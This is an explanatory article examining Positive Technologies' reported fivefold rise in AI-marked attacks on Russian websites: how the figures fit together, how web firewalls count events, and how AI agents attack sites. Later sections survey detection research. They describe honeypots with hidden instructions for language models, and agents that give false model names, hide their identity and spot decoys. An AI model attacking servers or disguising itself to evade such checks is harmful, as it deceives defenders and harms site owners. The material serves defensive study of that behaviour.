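# Positive Technologies' report of a fivefold rise in AI-assisted attacks on Russian websites

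## What was reported, and the background needed to read it

On 12 October 2026 the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti published figures from a study by Positive Technologies, a Russian cybersecurity company, on attacks on Russian websites. According to Vedomosti's *ИИ стал чаще атаковать сайты российских компаний* ("AI has begun attacking Russian companies' sites more often"), attempted intrusions using artificial intelligence rose about fivefold between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 1.7 million. Kommersant's *ИИ вооружил хакеров* (2026), published that evening, made a narrower claim, that attacks using language models rose fivefold. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and it can also write code and commands. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are built on language models.

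The figures come from a product that Positive Technologies sells. *Разведка, поиск слабых мест, попытка взлома. Хакеры передают ИИ-агентам этап за этапом* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the news site SecurityLab, describes the source as anonymised data from websites behind the company's cloud firewall, covering April to September 2026. A firewall of this kind logs each request that looks hostile. One attack can leave hundreds of entries, and an entry does not necessarily mean that anyone broke in.

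### Positive Technologies

The company sells software and services that protect corporate networks. Kommersant's *Безопасность подкрепилась деньгами* lists the five products that contributed most to its sales in the first nine months of 2026. MaxPatrol SIEM gathers security logs from across an organisation, and MaxPatrol VM tracks unrepaired weaknesses. PT NGFW filters network traffic, and PT Network Attack Discovery searches it for signs of intruders. The fifth, PT Application Firewall, protects websites and other web applications. The data for the study came from its cloud version, PT AF Cloud.

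Positive Technologies markets the cloud version as a monthly subscription for customers without the hardware or specialists to run a firewall themselves. A partner company installs it, which Positive Technologies says takes one day. Antipov (2026), in *Как защищать веб-ресурсы в эпоху ИИ-агентов*, describes two forms of the service, one in which the partner manages the protection and one in which the customer adapts and controls the firewall. The study therefore covers the clients of one commercial service, who may differ from Russian website owners in general.

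Positive Technologies is a large Russian information security company, listed on the Moscow Exchange under the ticker POSI. The Centre for Strategic Research, a Russian think tank, estimated that the company received 14.1% of Russian spending on information security in 2023, according to CNews' *Объем отгрузок Positive Technologies за первые 9 месяцев 2024 года* (2024). Kommersant reported that its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 48% on the year before, to 16.1 billion roubles, and that its net loss shrank from 5.8 billion roubles to 0.7 billion. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in April 2021, alleging that it supported Russian intelligence agencies, which the company denied.

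A loss at this point in the year is normal for the business because customers buy late. CNews' *Positive Technologies кратно сократила сезонные убытки* (2026) reports that the fourth quarter brought in 65% of the company's shipments (its own measure of products delivered) in 2025, and that management expects 55–60% in 2026. The study reached the newspapers at the start of this main selling season. Позитивные инвестиции's *ИИ-агенты стали в пять раз чаще искать способы взлома российских сайтов*, a post on the company's blog for investors, described AI as both a source of new threats and a long-term driver of demand for security products. In late November, an invitation to a company webinar about PT AF Cloud quoted one of the study's figures. The company that holds the data and decides what to count therefore also gains from a rising number, though this is not evidence that the count is wrong.

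### Requests, triggers and attacks

When someone opens a web page, the browser sends the website's server a short piece of text called a request. Suppose a visitor to an online bookshop types "Chekhov" into the search box. Stripped to its essentials, the request might look like this:

```
GET /search?author=Chekhov
User-Agent: Firefox
```

The first line is a request for the search page and includes the name to look up. The second is the User-Agent line, where the sender identifies its software. Real User-Agent lines are longer, and a real request has several more lines. The server looks up Chekhov in its database and sends back a page listing the books. Anyone can write a program that sends the same two lines without a browser, a thousand times a minute, with any name after "User-Agent".

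A web application firewall checks each request against a set of rules before the server receives it. One rule might check for fragments of SQL, the language in which websites query their databases. If the bookshop's programmers were careless, an attacker could type such a fragment into the search box instead of an author's name, and the database would run it as a command, perhaps returning the customer list. This attack is called SQL injection. Another rule might check for path traversal, in which the request contains a file path that leads out of the folder of public pages and into folders that visitors should never reach. The firewall can block these requests even while the flaw in the website remains. This is a large part of its appeal because flaws can go unrepaired for months or years, as Positive Technologies points out to customers.

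Each time a request matches a rule, the firewall records a trigger, which Positive Technologies calls a security event. Harmless requests can also match. For example, a visitor searching for books by O'Brien sends an apostrophe, which marks the end of a piece of text in SQL, and a crude rule may treat it as the start of an injection. The firewall then records a trigger even though there was no attack.

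An attempted attack is harder to count, since it depends on what the sender was trying to do. If a program tried 200 variants of an injection on the bookshop's search box and two rules fired on each, the log would show 400 triggers. Most people would call that one attempt, although a company could defensibly count 200. If the firewall blocked every request, or the search page had no flaw to exploit, the number of successful attacks would be zero. According to its product page, PT Application Firewall can link related events spread over time, so it could conceivably produce a count closer to the number of separate attempts. However, the product's published statistics count triggers. Antipov's November notice for the webinar defines an event as one firing of the protection, not a separate, unique attack.

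Positive Technologies separately counts successful attacks, which are those that cause harm such as stolen data or a stopped service. CNews' *В 2026 г. число кибератак на российские компании может вырасти на 35%* (2025) reported the company's estimate that Russia suffered 14–16% of the world's successful attacks between July 2024 and September 2025. CNews' *Positive Technologies впервые расследовала кибератаку, полностью реализованную ИИ-агентами* (2026) reported a single case that the company's incident investigators described in November 2026, in which the intruders got in through a misconfigured external service and were taking confidential data about three hours later. Investigators learn such details by examining the victim's systems, whereas a firewall trigger shows what somebody sent to the website and usually little about what happened afterwards.

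Much hostile traffic is scanning, which means sending many automated requests to find out what software a site runs and where it may be weak. A scanner might check the bookshop's site for a page that exists only in one old version of a popular shop program. If the page is there, the attacker knows which flaws to try. Scanning does no damage by itself, and security companies have some freedom in how they classify it. The Russian company Solar counts it as a web attack, and it made up 93% of the incidents Solar recorded in July 2026, according to CNews' *Хакеры атакуют российские компании под прикрытием ChatGPT, DeepSeek и Claude* (2026). The next step is exploitation, in which the attacker tries to use a weakness.

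Scanners are much older than language models. A traditional scanner runs a fixed list of checks and reports the results to a person. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can carry out a series of steps and choose each one based on the result of the last. An agent directed at the bookshop might request the front page, work out from the reply which shop software the site uses, send a request suited to that software, read the error message and try again with a corrected version. According to Antipov's October article, an attacker can use such an agent to survey what a company exposes to the internet, test for common weaknesses and prepare requests for the next stage.

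The server receives all of this as lines of text like those in the Chekhov search. Nothing in a request proves that a language model wrote it, so a security company has to infer whether one did from signs, which Positive Technologies calls AI markers.

### How the report spread

Vedomosti wrote that it had seen the study. Most of its article is for subscribers only, but the free opening includes the fivefold rise and the 1.7 million figure. Vedomosti also reports there that the share of AI attacks among all threats grew from 1.1% to 5.6%, and that suspicious requests connected with AI triggered protection systems 31 million times, 65% more than in the previous quarter. It adds that representatives of two other Russian companies, the security firm BI.ZONE and the cloud provider Cloud.ru, confirmed the upward trend.

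Other outlets picked up the story within hours. Vesti, the state television news service, ran it the same day with some detail on monthly changes in activity. It credited the research jointly to Positive Technologies, BI.ZONE and Cloud.ru, whereas Vedomosti had named the last two only as commentators. Klerk.ru's *Число ИИ-атак на российские сайты выросло в пять раз за квартал*, on a site for accountants and small businesses, made the same distinction as Vedomosti. Neither retelling quotes BI.ZONE or Cloud.ru or gives a number from them, so their confirmation adds little beyond agreement that such attacks are rising. CNews' *BI.Zone WAF* (2026) reported a related claim that BI.ZONE made in July, that targeted attacks using AI had grown by 93% during 2025 and had tripled again since the start of 2026. Targeted attacks are not the same as firewall triggers, however, and we cannot tell from the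 July statement what the firm told Vedomosti in October.

Two fuller accounts appeared on SecurityLab, which carries the company's advertising and hosts its investor blog. Antipov's article came out on the afternoon of 12 October and led with the 65% rise in events. The investor blog followed on 13 October with the fivefold rise in its headline. Neither mentions 1.7 million attacks. In both, exploitation attempts rose from 1.1% to 5.6% of the events with AI markers, and the blog's "five times" refers to that increase, whereas Vedomosti had presented the same percentages as the share of AI attacks among all threats. The meaning of the 1.7 million figure depends on which description is right.

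There is good reason to prefer the SecurityLab versions on this point. Positive Technologies writes the blog, refers there to PT AF Cloud as "our" product, and gives figures that agree with Antipov's article wherever the two overlap. A notice under the post states that blog material reflects its authors' personal views and may not match a company's official position, but this appears to be the website's standard disclaimer. Vedomosti kept to its own wording when it repeated the claim on 15 October, at the end of *Positive Technologies передала разбор киберинцидентов ИИ-моделям* (2026), an article about another of the company's products.

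The study was reported again in December, in a story by the newspaper Izvestia about bots, the automated programs that visit websites. CNews' *Прирученные хакерами нейросети громят сайты российских компаний* relayed the story on 3 December, and Klerk.ru's *Число вредоносных запросов с ИИ-маркерами выросло на 65%* covered the same material. Both articles omitted the fivefold rise and the 1.7 million. They kept the 65% but applied it to malicious requests, whereas the company had counted security events. They also presented it alongside other firms' figures for bots in general, including bots that collect prices or buy up tickets for resale.

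Klerk.ru also linked a jump in August to the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In October, Positive Technologies' blog had suggested only that new models might explain the jump, with a delay while attackers learned to use them.

Together, these accounts report the source of the data, the period, the quarterly totals of AI-marked events, the relative size of the monthly changes and a breakdown by attack type. None of them gives the AI markers, the number of websites covered or the monthly totals.

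## The published figures and whether they fit together

The October accounts disagree about what the two percentages measure. The table therefore gives each third-quarter figure with the description attached to it.

| Figure | What it describes | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million, about 5 times the second quarter | Attempted intrusions using AI | Vedomosti |
| 1.1% rising to 5.6% | Share of AI attacks in all threats | Vedomosti, Vesti |
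| 1.1% rising to 5.6% | Share of exploitation attempts among events with AI markers | Antipov, investor blog |
| 31 million, up 65% | Triggers on suspicious requests connected with AI | Vedomosti |
| 19 million rising to 31 million | Security events with signs of AI use | Investor blog |
| Up 12% | All security events | Antipov |
| August 3.8 times July, September almost 3 times July | Events with AI markers | Antipov, investor blog, Vesti |
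| 59%, 24% and 10% | Triggers from SQL injection, path traversal and command injection | Antipov |

Depending on which of the two descriptions of the percentages is correct, AI-attributed attacks (attempted attacks that a security company counts as made with AI, whether or not they were) rose either fivefold or eightfold in a quarter. Whether anyone has published these attacks' share of all threats also depends on which description is correct.

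### If the number of attacks rose fivefold

Taken alone, Vedomosti's first two figures are consistent. If the 1.7 million attacks in the third quarter were about five times the second-quarter number, there were about 0.34 million in the second quarter. If the 1.7 million made up 5.6% of all threats, there were about 30.4 million threats of every kind in the third quarter. Dividing 0.34 million by the second-quarter share of 1.1% gives a total of 30.9 million for that quarter. The total would have stayed nearly flat, so the number of attacks and their share would have grown by about the same factor.

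The third figure, Vedomosti's 31 million triggers on AI-linked requests alone, is hard to reconcile with the others. If threats and triggers are the same unit, the AI-linked count would be as large as the total while also being 5.6% of it. It would also have grown by 65% in a quarter when the total did not grow.

Antipov's figure of a 12% rise in all security events is a smaller problem. If the total grew by that much while the share rose from 1.1% to 5.6%, the count would have grown to about 5.7 times its earlier level. A journalist would more naturally call that "almost six", but "about five" is not far off.

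The phrase "all threats" could make sense if the 31 million events were the AI attacks and the percentages were their share of everything the firewall recorded, but this reading conflicts with the rise Antipov reports. It would mean that the total fell by two thirds, from about 1.7 billion events in the second quarter to about 550 million in the third.

### If the share rose fivefold

According to the investor blog, the percentages are the share of AI-marked events that were attempts to exploit a weakness. On that basis, there would be about 1.74 million such attempts (5.6% of 31 million), which rounds to the 1.7 million in Vedomosti. Neither account on SecurityLab contains the 1.7 million figure, so the match is good evidence that the newspaper's figure is this subset of the 31 million.

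This changes the second-quarter figures. Dividing 31 million by 1.65 gives 18.8 million events, consistent with the blog's 19 million, and 1.1% of that is about 0.21 million. Exploitation attempts rose about eightfold, from 0.21 million to 1.74 million, while their share of all events rose fivefold.

The two growth rates differ because the total number of AI-marked events also grew. Suppose the bookshop's firewall recorded 1,000 AI-marked events in spring, of which 11 were exploitation attempts, and 1,650 in summer, of which 92 were. The share of exploitation attempts rose fivefold, from 1.1% to 5.6%, while their number rose more than eightfold, from 11 to 92.

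Rounding cannot explain this gap. The published 1.1% could be anything from 1.05% to 1.15% before rounding, the 5.6% anything from 5.55% to 5.65%, and the 65% anything from 64.5% to 65.5%. Across those ranges, the count rose by a factor of between 7.9 and 8.9. If there had been 0.34 million attempts in the second quarter, they would have made up 1.8% of that quarter's events, which could not have been rounded to 1.1%.

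Most likely, someone mistakenly reported the growth in the share as growth in the count after the figures left the company's analysts and before they were published. If so, the headline understated the growth in exploitation attempts and greatly overstated how much of the overall threat they represent.

The breakdown by type of attack also supports the blog's description. Antipov reports that SQL injection, path traversal and command injection together caused about 93% of triggers. (In command injection, the attacker gets the server to run an operating system command.) All three exploit a weakness, so if the 93% referred to the 31 million, nearly 29 million events would be exploitation attempts, but these made up only 5.6% of the total. If it refers to the 1.7 million, there were about 1 million triggers for SQL injection, 0.4 million for path traversal and 0.17 million for command injection.

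None of the accounts gives AI's share of all threats, but the growth rates indicate how much it changed. AI-marked events grew by 65% and all events by 12%, so the AI-marked share of the total grew by about 47% (1.65 / 1.12 ≈ 1.47), far less than a fivefold rise.

The figures also allow a rough upper limit on the AI-marked share of events. AI-marked events increased by about 12 million. If other events did not fall, that increase accounted for at most all of the 12% growth in total events, so the firewall recorded at least 100 million events in the second quarter and about 114 million in the third. AI-marked events would then be at most about 27% of the third-quarter total, and AI-marked exploitation attempts at most about 1.5%. If other events did fall, both limits would be higher.

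### If triggers and attacks are different units

Vedomosti's figures could all be correct if the 1.7 million and the 31 million count different things. The newspaper described the first as attempted intrusions and the second as triggers of protection systems, and one attack can cause many triggers. Perhaps the company grouped its triggers into separate attacks and counted those. In that case there were about 18 triggers per attack in the third quarter, and about 55 in the second, when there were 18.8 million triggers and 0.34 million attacks.

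A fall from 55 to 18 is plausible. An AI agent that has identified a site's software can skip checks that a traditional scanner would run anyway. A firewall that cuts off a hostile sender sooner would also lower the figure.

The firewall's ability to link related events might allow such a count, but nobody at the company has described making one. This explanation also requires two unlikely things: that the blog is wrong about its own product's percentages, and that 5.6% of 31 million comes to 1.7 million by coincidence. The simpler conclusion is that both numbers count triggers, and the smaller is part of the larger.

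The 1.7 million triggers, then, probably came from far fewer separate attempts, but the number is unknown. At 400 triggers per attempt, as in the earlier bookshop example, there would have been about 4,300 attempts. The true ratio could be much higher or lower, and it may have changed between the quarters.

### July, August and September

The missing monthly totals can be estimated from the ratios between months. If July's total was *x*, August's was 3.8*x* and September's, at "almost three times" July's, was about 2.9*x*. The quarter's total of 31 million was therefore about 7.7*x*, which puts July at about 4 million. The last column of the table divides the 1.7 million exploitation attempts in the same proportions, assuming they followed the same monthly pattern.

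| | All AI-marked events | Exploitation attempts, if they followed the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average month, April to June | 6.3 million | 0.07 million |
| July | 4.0 million | 0.22 million |
| August | 15.3 million | 0.84 million |
| September | 11.7 million | 0.64 million |

July was an unusually quiet month for AI-marked events, more than a third below the monthly average for the second quarter. Antipov calls it the July minimum. Comparing later months with July therefore makes their increases look larger. August was 3.8 times as high as July but only 2.4 times the second-quarter average, and September was 1.9 times that average. Antipov writes that activity fell slightly in September, but by these ratios it fell by almost a quarter.

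August accounted for most of the quarter's 65% rise. It had about 9 million more events than the spring average and September had more than 5 million more, while July had more than 2 million fewer. September's total was nearly double the spring level, so the increase lasted at least a month beyond the August peak. Solar also first saw hostile requests falsely naming AI services in August, according to CNews' *«Солар»: хакеры атаковали российские компании под видом DeepSeeek, ChatGPT и Perplexity* (2026).

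Exploitation attempts could have followed this pattern only if they rose suddenly at the start of July. In the last column, July, the month with the fewest AI-marked events, has three times the spring average of AI-marked exploitation attempts. July would still have about twice the average if the second quarter had 0.34 million attempts, as Vedomosti's wording implies.

That could have happened, but the shares may also have changed later. If exploitation attempts were still 1.1% of events in July, there were about 44,000 that month. Nearly all of the 1.7 million would then have come in August and September, at an average of 6.3% of events. The accounts on SecurityLab apply the monthly ratios only to AI-marked events as a whole, so we can't tell which happened. The company's published figures therefore don't show that AI-attributed attacks rose 3.8 times in August.

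The jump after July was not confined to traffic with AI markers. Antipov reports that events connected with React and Next.js, two widely used tools for building websites, were 3.2 times July's level in August and 6.3 times in September. Scanners were still looking for sites that had not fixed software flaws made public months earlier. Part of the AI-marked increase may come from the same wave of scanning. But AI-marked traffic fell in September while React and Next.js events rose, so the scanning probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

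### A small starting number and no earlier year

The eightfold rise in exploitation triggers started from a small base, which makes a large multiple easier to reach. The second quarter's 0.21 million triggers amount to about 2,300 a day across every website behind the cloud firewall. A program sending a thousand hostile requests a minute, each firing one rule, would produce that many in three and a half hours and the third quarter's 1.7 million in a little over a day. The rise could therefore have come from a handful of sustained scans, one persistent attacker with a long list of sites, or a broad change in how thousands of attackers work. Telling these apart would require the number of senders and the number of websites they targeted, and the company has published neither.

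Growth in the customer base is a poor explanation for most of the increase, unless the new customers attracted an unusual amount of AI-marked traffic. Adding more websites would have raised the number of ordinary events too, and all events together grew by only 12%.

Almost none of the events the company marked as AI in the second quarter were exploitation attempts. Antipov cites Pavel Parkhomets, the product manager of PT AF Cloud, as saying that relatively harmless AI crawlers, which collect the contents of web pages, were being replaced by tools that behave more like vulnerability scanners. The percentages fit that description, but 94.4% of AI-marked events in the third quarter were still not exploitation attempts. Those other events grew from about 18.6 million to 29.3 million and accounted for roughly seven eighths of the total increase.

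The study covers only April to September 2026, so it has no comparison with the same months of 2025. That comparison matters because attacks on Russian organisations can change a great deal from one quarter to the next for reasons unrelated to AI markers. Kommersant's *Квартал повышенной киберпреступности* (2025) reports that RED Security, another Russian security company, counted more than 42,000 attacks in the third quarter of 2025, with August the busiest month of the year so far. The quarter accounted for 40% of the year's total up to then, compared with 24% a year earlier. An even spread over nine months would give 33%. Late-summer peaks therefore happened before 2026 but not every year, so there is no standard seasonal rise to subtract from the 2026 figures.

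The second quarter of 2026 may also have been a low baseline. CNews' *Solar JSOC* (2026) reports that Solar's monitoring centre recorded 31,700 customer-confirmed incidents between January and September. The number dipped in the second quarter, then reached a record 14,300 in the third. The first two quarters together had 17,400 incidents and the second had fewer than the first, so the third-quarter figure must have been at least 64% above the second. The nine-month total was only 38% higher than a year earlier. Most of Solar's incidents were malware infections, so they can't be used to check website traffic directly, but they show how much larger a rise can look when it is measured from the second quarter.

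Positive Technologies publishes annual comparisons for other measures. It found that successful attacks on Russian organisations rose 40% in the year to September 2026, as CNews reported in November. The figures for AI-marked events cover only two quarters, which is too few to establish a trend. An annual comparison would help even if the count for 2025 turned out to be close to zero, because it would show whether the spring of 2026 was typical or a lull.

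### Why December's stories gave 65%

Vedomosti and SecurityLab had already reported the 65% figure in October, so the December articles were not a correction. That figure is the growth in all AI-marked events, while "fivefold" properly refers to the rise in the share of exploitation attempts among them. Izvestia's story covered bots of every kind, many of which never try to break into anything, so it made sense to use the broader count.

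The 65% rise is also the safer figure to repeat, because every account that gives it agrees on its size and on the two quarters it compares. CNews stressed that the rise took one quarter, not a year. A rise over one quarter is weaker evidence of a lasting change than the same rise over a year, although it sounds more impressive.

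## How a security company decides that a request came from AI

When an AI agent attacks a website, the language model writes commands, such as one to fetch a page, and a program on the attacker's machine runs them and passes the replies back to the model. The website communicates only with that machine, never directly with the model.

Suppose the bookshop's firewall logs this request:

```
GET /search?author=O'Brien
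User-Agent: curl/7.88.1
```

Curl is a common command-line program for fetching web pages. A person, a ten-year-old script or an AI agent could have run the same curl command, and the text of the request would be identical. The firewall also has the sender's network address, the technical details of the connection and the time of arrival, but these don't prove which of them sent the request either. An AI marker can therefore only be a feature that is more common in AI traffic than in other traffic.

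A security company also has to decide which requests count as AI-assisted. An attacker might ask a chatbot to write an ordinary scanner and then run it for months without using a model again. Those requests would look like any other scanner's, even though a language model helped produce them. Positive Technologies has not said whether it would want to count them.

To measure how well a marker works, researchers need traffic whose origin they already know. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, produced some by sending AI agents to attack honeypots, which are decoy servers that attract attackers and record what they do. The study used 15 language models and four harnesses, the programs that run a model's commands. Each agent got a fresh machine with the usual network tools and one of seven tasks, such as obtaining a working login or copying sensitive data. The decoys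 offered something valuable but required the agent to give information about itself first. One released secret keys only to a caller that named its language model and wrote several short work records. By combining the model names the agents gave with their writing style, the researchers identified the right model in 90–92% of runs on two decoys.

But every attacker in that experiment was an AI agent, so the study measured how well the researchers could tell agents apart. It did not measure how often their methods would mistake an ordinary scanner for an agent, which is the error that matters most for a firewall's count. The study is still useful for judging individual markers.

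### Names and network addresses

The User-Agent line is the easiest marker to use. OpenAI's crawler GPTBot, for example, includes its name there, and a firewall needs only a list of such names to count its requests. This method detects AI services that give their real names, and most of their operators have no reason to hide them.

Checking the User-Agent line for an AI service's name misses agents that work through ordinary software. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues describe request by request, the model Kimi-K3 used curl to attack a decoy, so every User-Agent line named curl. The check also wrongly flags anyone who writes an AI service's name in the line, as attackers on Russian companies began doing in August 2026, according to CNews.

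AI agents often misreport which model they run on. When a decoy required a model name, agents gave one in 95% of runs, but in 32% of runs they gave at least one false name. Of the 16,925 names sent, 7,854 did not match the model that sent them. Many of these were placeholders or the names of retired models, and 13 of the 15 models at some point gave the name of the same 2024 version of Claude. An attacker's request that names Claude may therefore come from an agent running on a different model.

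A network address is harder to fake because the website sends its reply there. Some AI companies make their agents easy to recognise. *A Whole New World* (2025), a paper on web pages that only AI agents can see, reports that OpenAI has published details that identify its agents. If a request names OpenAI's GPTBot as its sender but comes from an address that does not belong to OpenAI, the name is false. The sender may still be another AI agent, because the person using it can give a false name.

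Checking IP addresses works best for AI services that visit websites from their own computers. It misses the arrangement described above, in which requests come from a machine the attacker owns or rents. The company could also mistake a harmless request for an attack, because a request from a genuine ChatGPT address may come from a customer who has asked ChatGPT to compare book prices.

### Traces of agent tools

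Harnesses produce their own patterns of requests, whichever model they run. Some have a built-in page-fetching tool that always sends the same User-Agent line or retries refused requests in a characteristic way. A firewall could record these patterns through ordinary logging.

Other signs appear only when the defender tests for them. Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy that delayed one answer for 150 seconds, because harnesses differ in how long they wait before giving up on a command. The decoy also leaked three fake credentials. Some harnesses blank out the middle of anything that looks like a password before the model reads it, each in its own way. If the attacker then tried to log in with a shortened password, dots included, the researchers could tell which harness had shortened it.

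These tests let them identify which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. In about half of those runs, the evidence was firm, and it never pointed to the wrong harness. In the rest, the evidence only favoured one harness, because the model itself could have caused the same behaviour. Three of the failures were sessions of four to six requests, which were too short for any test to give a result. A real bookshop would have trouble using this method because it can't make customers wait two and a half minutes for a page.

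Agents that work through a web browser leave additional traces. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied six systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found differences in how they assemble requests and set up encrypted connections. These differences, combined with the agents' actions in the browser, distinguished the agents from people and traditional crawlers. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) also sent AI tools to decoy websites to collect such fingerprints.

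Browser details alone may not be enough to identify an AI agent. In *FP-Agent*, Wang and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and a group of people book flights, shop and use a forum on a decoy website. Several agents shared the same browser details, but the way they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse distinguished them from people and from each other. The researchers' detector recognised all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large company that protects websites, recognised one. A firewall that inspects only requests would not detect typing or scrolling, and an agent using curl does neither.

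Treating tool traces as signs of AI wrongly flags a lot of harmless automation. *A Whole New World* points out that many AI agents use Selenium, Puppeteer or Playwright, which are programming libraries for controlling a browser. Web developers also use these libraries to test their own sites, with no language model involved.

Correctly identifying an agent gives little information about what it is doing. Three of the four harnesses in *Say Shibboleth* are popular general-purpose assistants. Клерк.ру says online businesses face a separate problem in distinguishing malicious bots from AI agents that help customers find and order goods. If a customer's shopping assistant searched the bookshop for O'Brien and set off a crude injection rule, the firewall would record an event correctly marked as AI, even though no attack had taken place.

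### The wording of a request

Language models have recognisable writing habits. Pasquini and colleagues split each agent's text into fragments of two to five characters and compared the pattern with samples from known models. With this comparison alone, they identified the right model out of 15 in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing. When the samples didn't include the agent's task, accuracy on the first decoy fell to 36%.

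When agents tried to hide their identity, their writing style identified them more reliably than the names they gave. The researchers told six models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. Identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by style fell only from 81% to 77%.

However, the decoys required long passages of prose, and most web requests contain none. A request that searches a site for an author, for example, shows little style. An injection attempt may contain more text, but AI agents and traditional scanners can use the same well-known commands. Antipov writes that AI is not creating fundamentally new hacking techniques in the traffic that Positive Technologies studied, so the wording of a request may do little to show that it came from AI.

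Writing style is more useful where visitors write at length, such as in a review or a message to customer support, but it would also flag customers who had a chatbot write their book review.

### Timing and reactions to replies

A model needs time to read a reply and write the next command, so an agent often pauses between requests. In the Kimi-K3 run, ten consecutive requests arrived three to nine seconds apart, and most contained a newly written paragraph. A person would have needed longer to write them, and a simple script could have sent all ten at once.

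An agent can also write a script. In another run, a Grok model identified itself to a decoy by its true name and then by four other names, all within 0.4 seconds. That is too fast for it to have written each request separately, so it probably used a short program it had written. A timing test would miss bursts like this one. It would also wrongly flag ordinary scanners that wait a few seconds between requests to avoid overloading a site. Several people sharing one network address can also together produce almost any timing pattern.

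How a sender reacts to replies is stronger evidence, at least when the reply takes some understanding. One agent in the study sent a decoy an empty opening message and got back an error listing the missing fields. Two seconds later it resent the message with every field filled in. A program running a fixed list of checks could not have done this unless its programmer had anticipated the error.

Conventional SQL injection tools can be programmed to recognise a database from its error message and choose their next command to suit it. People also adapt, though more slowly. A rule that attributed all adaptation to AI would mislabel both, and it would miss any AI agent that sent only one or two requests. The firewall makes such misses more likely, because an attacker whose first request it blocks gets no useful reply to adapt to.

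### Decoys on the open internet

Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, made an early count of AI agents among real attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes a decoy server that attackers could try to log in to over SSH, the standard way of controlling a server remotely. The decoy's replies contained hidden instructions for language models, which an AI agent might follow but a conventional program would ignore. In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, called the results preliminary and warned that the sample covered only a small part of internet traffic.

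Palisade also checked timing, and it combined the two tests to reduce false positives, according to its *LLM Honeypot Explainer*. The project's website, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later listed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 had followed a hidden instruction, and the three had also passed the timing test. The number of AI agents counted therefore depends on how much evidence the researchers require.

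Neither figure is a guide to 2026, because models have become far more capable since 2024 and better at spotting hidden instructions. In a separate experiment, Pasquini and colleagues planted a hidden instruction asking for the model's name on decoys that five models attacked. None of 30 runs produced the true name, though the same question produced it in 14 of 15 runs when it was built into the normal procedure for connecting. The agents responded to the planted instruction 27 times, with empty messages or invented names, so it could still reveal that a language model was reading the page. But every agent recognised the trick during the attack, and more than half of those whose reactions the researchers analysed then called the server a trap because of it.

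Hidden instructions also draw responses from crawlers that are not attacking anything. *Prompt Injection Experiment* describes a test on ordinary web pages in which crawlers identifying themselves as GPTBot and Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu, responded to some of the instructions. GPTBot tried all three versions but left its name blank or sent back the unfilled placeholder.

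*Cloak, Honey, Trap* presents 15 techniques for deceiving AI attackers, most of which do not rely on planted instructions. They include fake data designed specifically to lure language models. The paper tests them on hacking exercises, so its results provide little information about how many AI agents attack real servers.

A decoy website recorded traffic closer to the kind that Positive Technologies counts. According to daily.dev's summary, *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild Using Reverse Prompt Injection*, the site received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit point of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The sender switched between curl, Python and a browser, found fake passwords in a page's hidden comments and changed approach partway through. An AI agent is a reasonable explanation, but this was one session, nobody confirmed what was behind it, and a skilled person with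 a few scripts could have done much the same. A Tor exit point can also carry several people's traffic at once.

Pasquini and colleagues have also put some of their decoys on the internet. One identified a DeepSeek model running in DeepSeek's own harness, a combination they had not used in the laboratory. They describe such findings as sparse and give no total. None of these later studies updates Palisade's figure of one in a million.

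Decoys also have limits. An attacker who recognises one can leave, so counts from decoys may miss the more careful attackers. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI hacking tool correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues to look for, and in 19% when they didn't.

### What Positive Technologies has disclosed

The company has never described its evidence beyond brief labels. Antipov refers to requests with "explicit AI markers", and the company writes on its investor blog of events with "signs" of AI use. It used the word "signs" again in November, when it repeated the 65% rise in an announcement about connecting AI agents to its own products, CNews reported. By December, CNews was writing only of "AI markers".

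Positive Technologies may have identified AI requests by a name in the User-Agent line, since the word "explicit" fits that better than a judgement about timing or style. Pavel Parkhomets's remark that AI crawlers were giving way to scanner-like tools also suggests this, because crawlers are the AI traffic most likely to carry such a name. If this guess is right, the count depends mainly on the marker that is easiest to fake, and it leaves out agents that work through ordinary software.

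We don't know whether one marker was enough to label an event, whether the company checked names against network addresses, or how often its labels were wrong. We also don't know whether it used the same markers from April to September, which matters most for the growth figures. If analysts added several new AI tools to their list in August, the count could have jumped even if the traffic had not changed.

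The company has a good reason not to publish its full list, since attackers could use it to avoid being counted. It could still publish its error rates and say whether the list changed during the study, which would help readers judge the figures without helping attackers much.

### How errors could change the count

Suppose a firewall records 30 million events in a quarter, and attackers used AI for 1% of them, or 300,000. The markers catch 60% of these, but they also mislabel 0.5% of the other 29.7 million events as AI-assisted. The invented figures in the table show the effect of changing one or two of these rates.

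| | Starting quarter | More wrong labels | More AI, less of it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 30 million | 30 million | 30 million |
| Really made with AI | 300,000 (1%) | 300,000 (1%) | 1,500,000 (5%) |
| AI events that the markers catch | 180,000 (60%) | 180,000 (60%) | 180,000 (12%) |
| Other events wrongly labelled AI | 148,500 (0.5%) | 1,499,850 (5.05%) | 142,500 (0.5%) |
| Total labelled AI | 328,500 | 1,679,850 | 322,500 |
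| Reported share | 1.1% | 5.6% | 1.1% |

In the second column of figures, attackers' use of AI stays the same while the rate of wrong labels rises from 0.5% to 5.05%. The reported share then rises from 1.1% to 5.6% and the count rises fivefold to about 1.7 million, which matches the figures in Vedomosti. The rate of wrong labels could rise even if the analysts were as careful as before, for example if attackers with ordinary scanners started writing "ChatGPT" in the User-Agent line.

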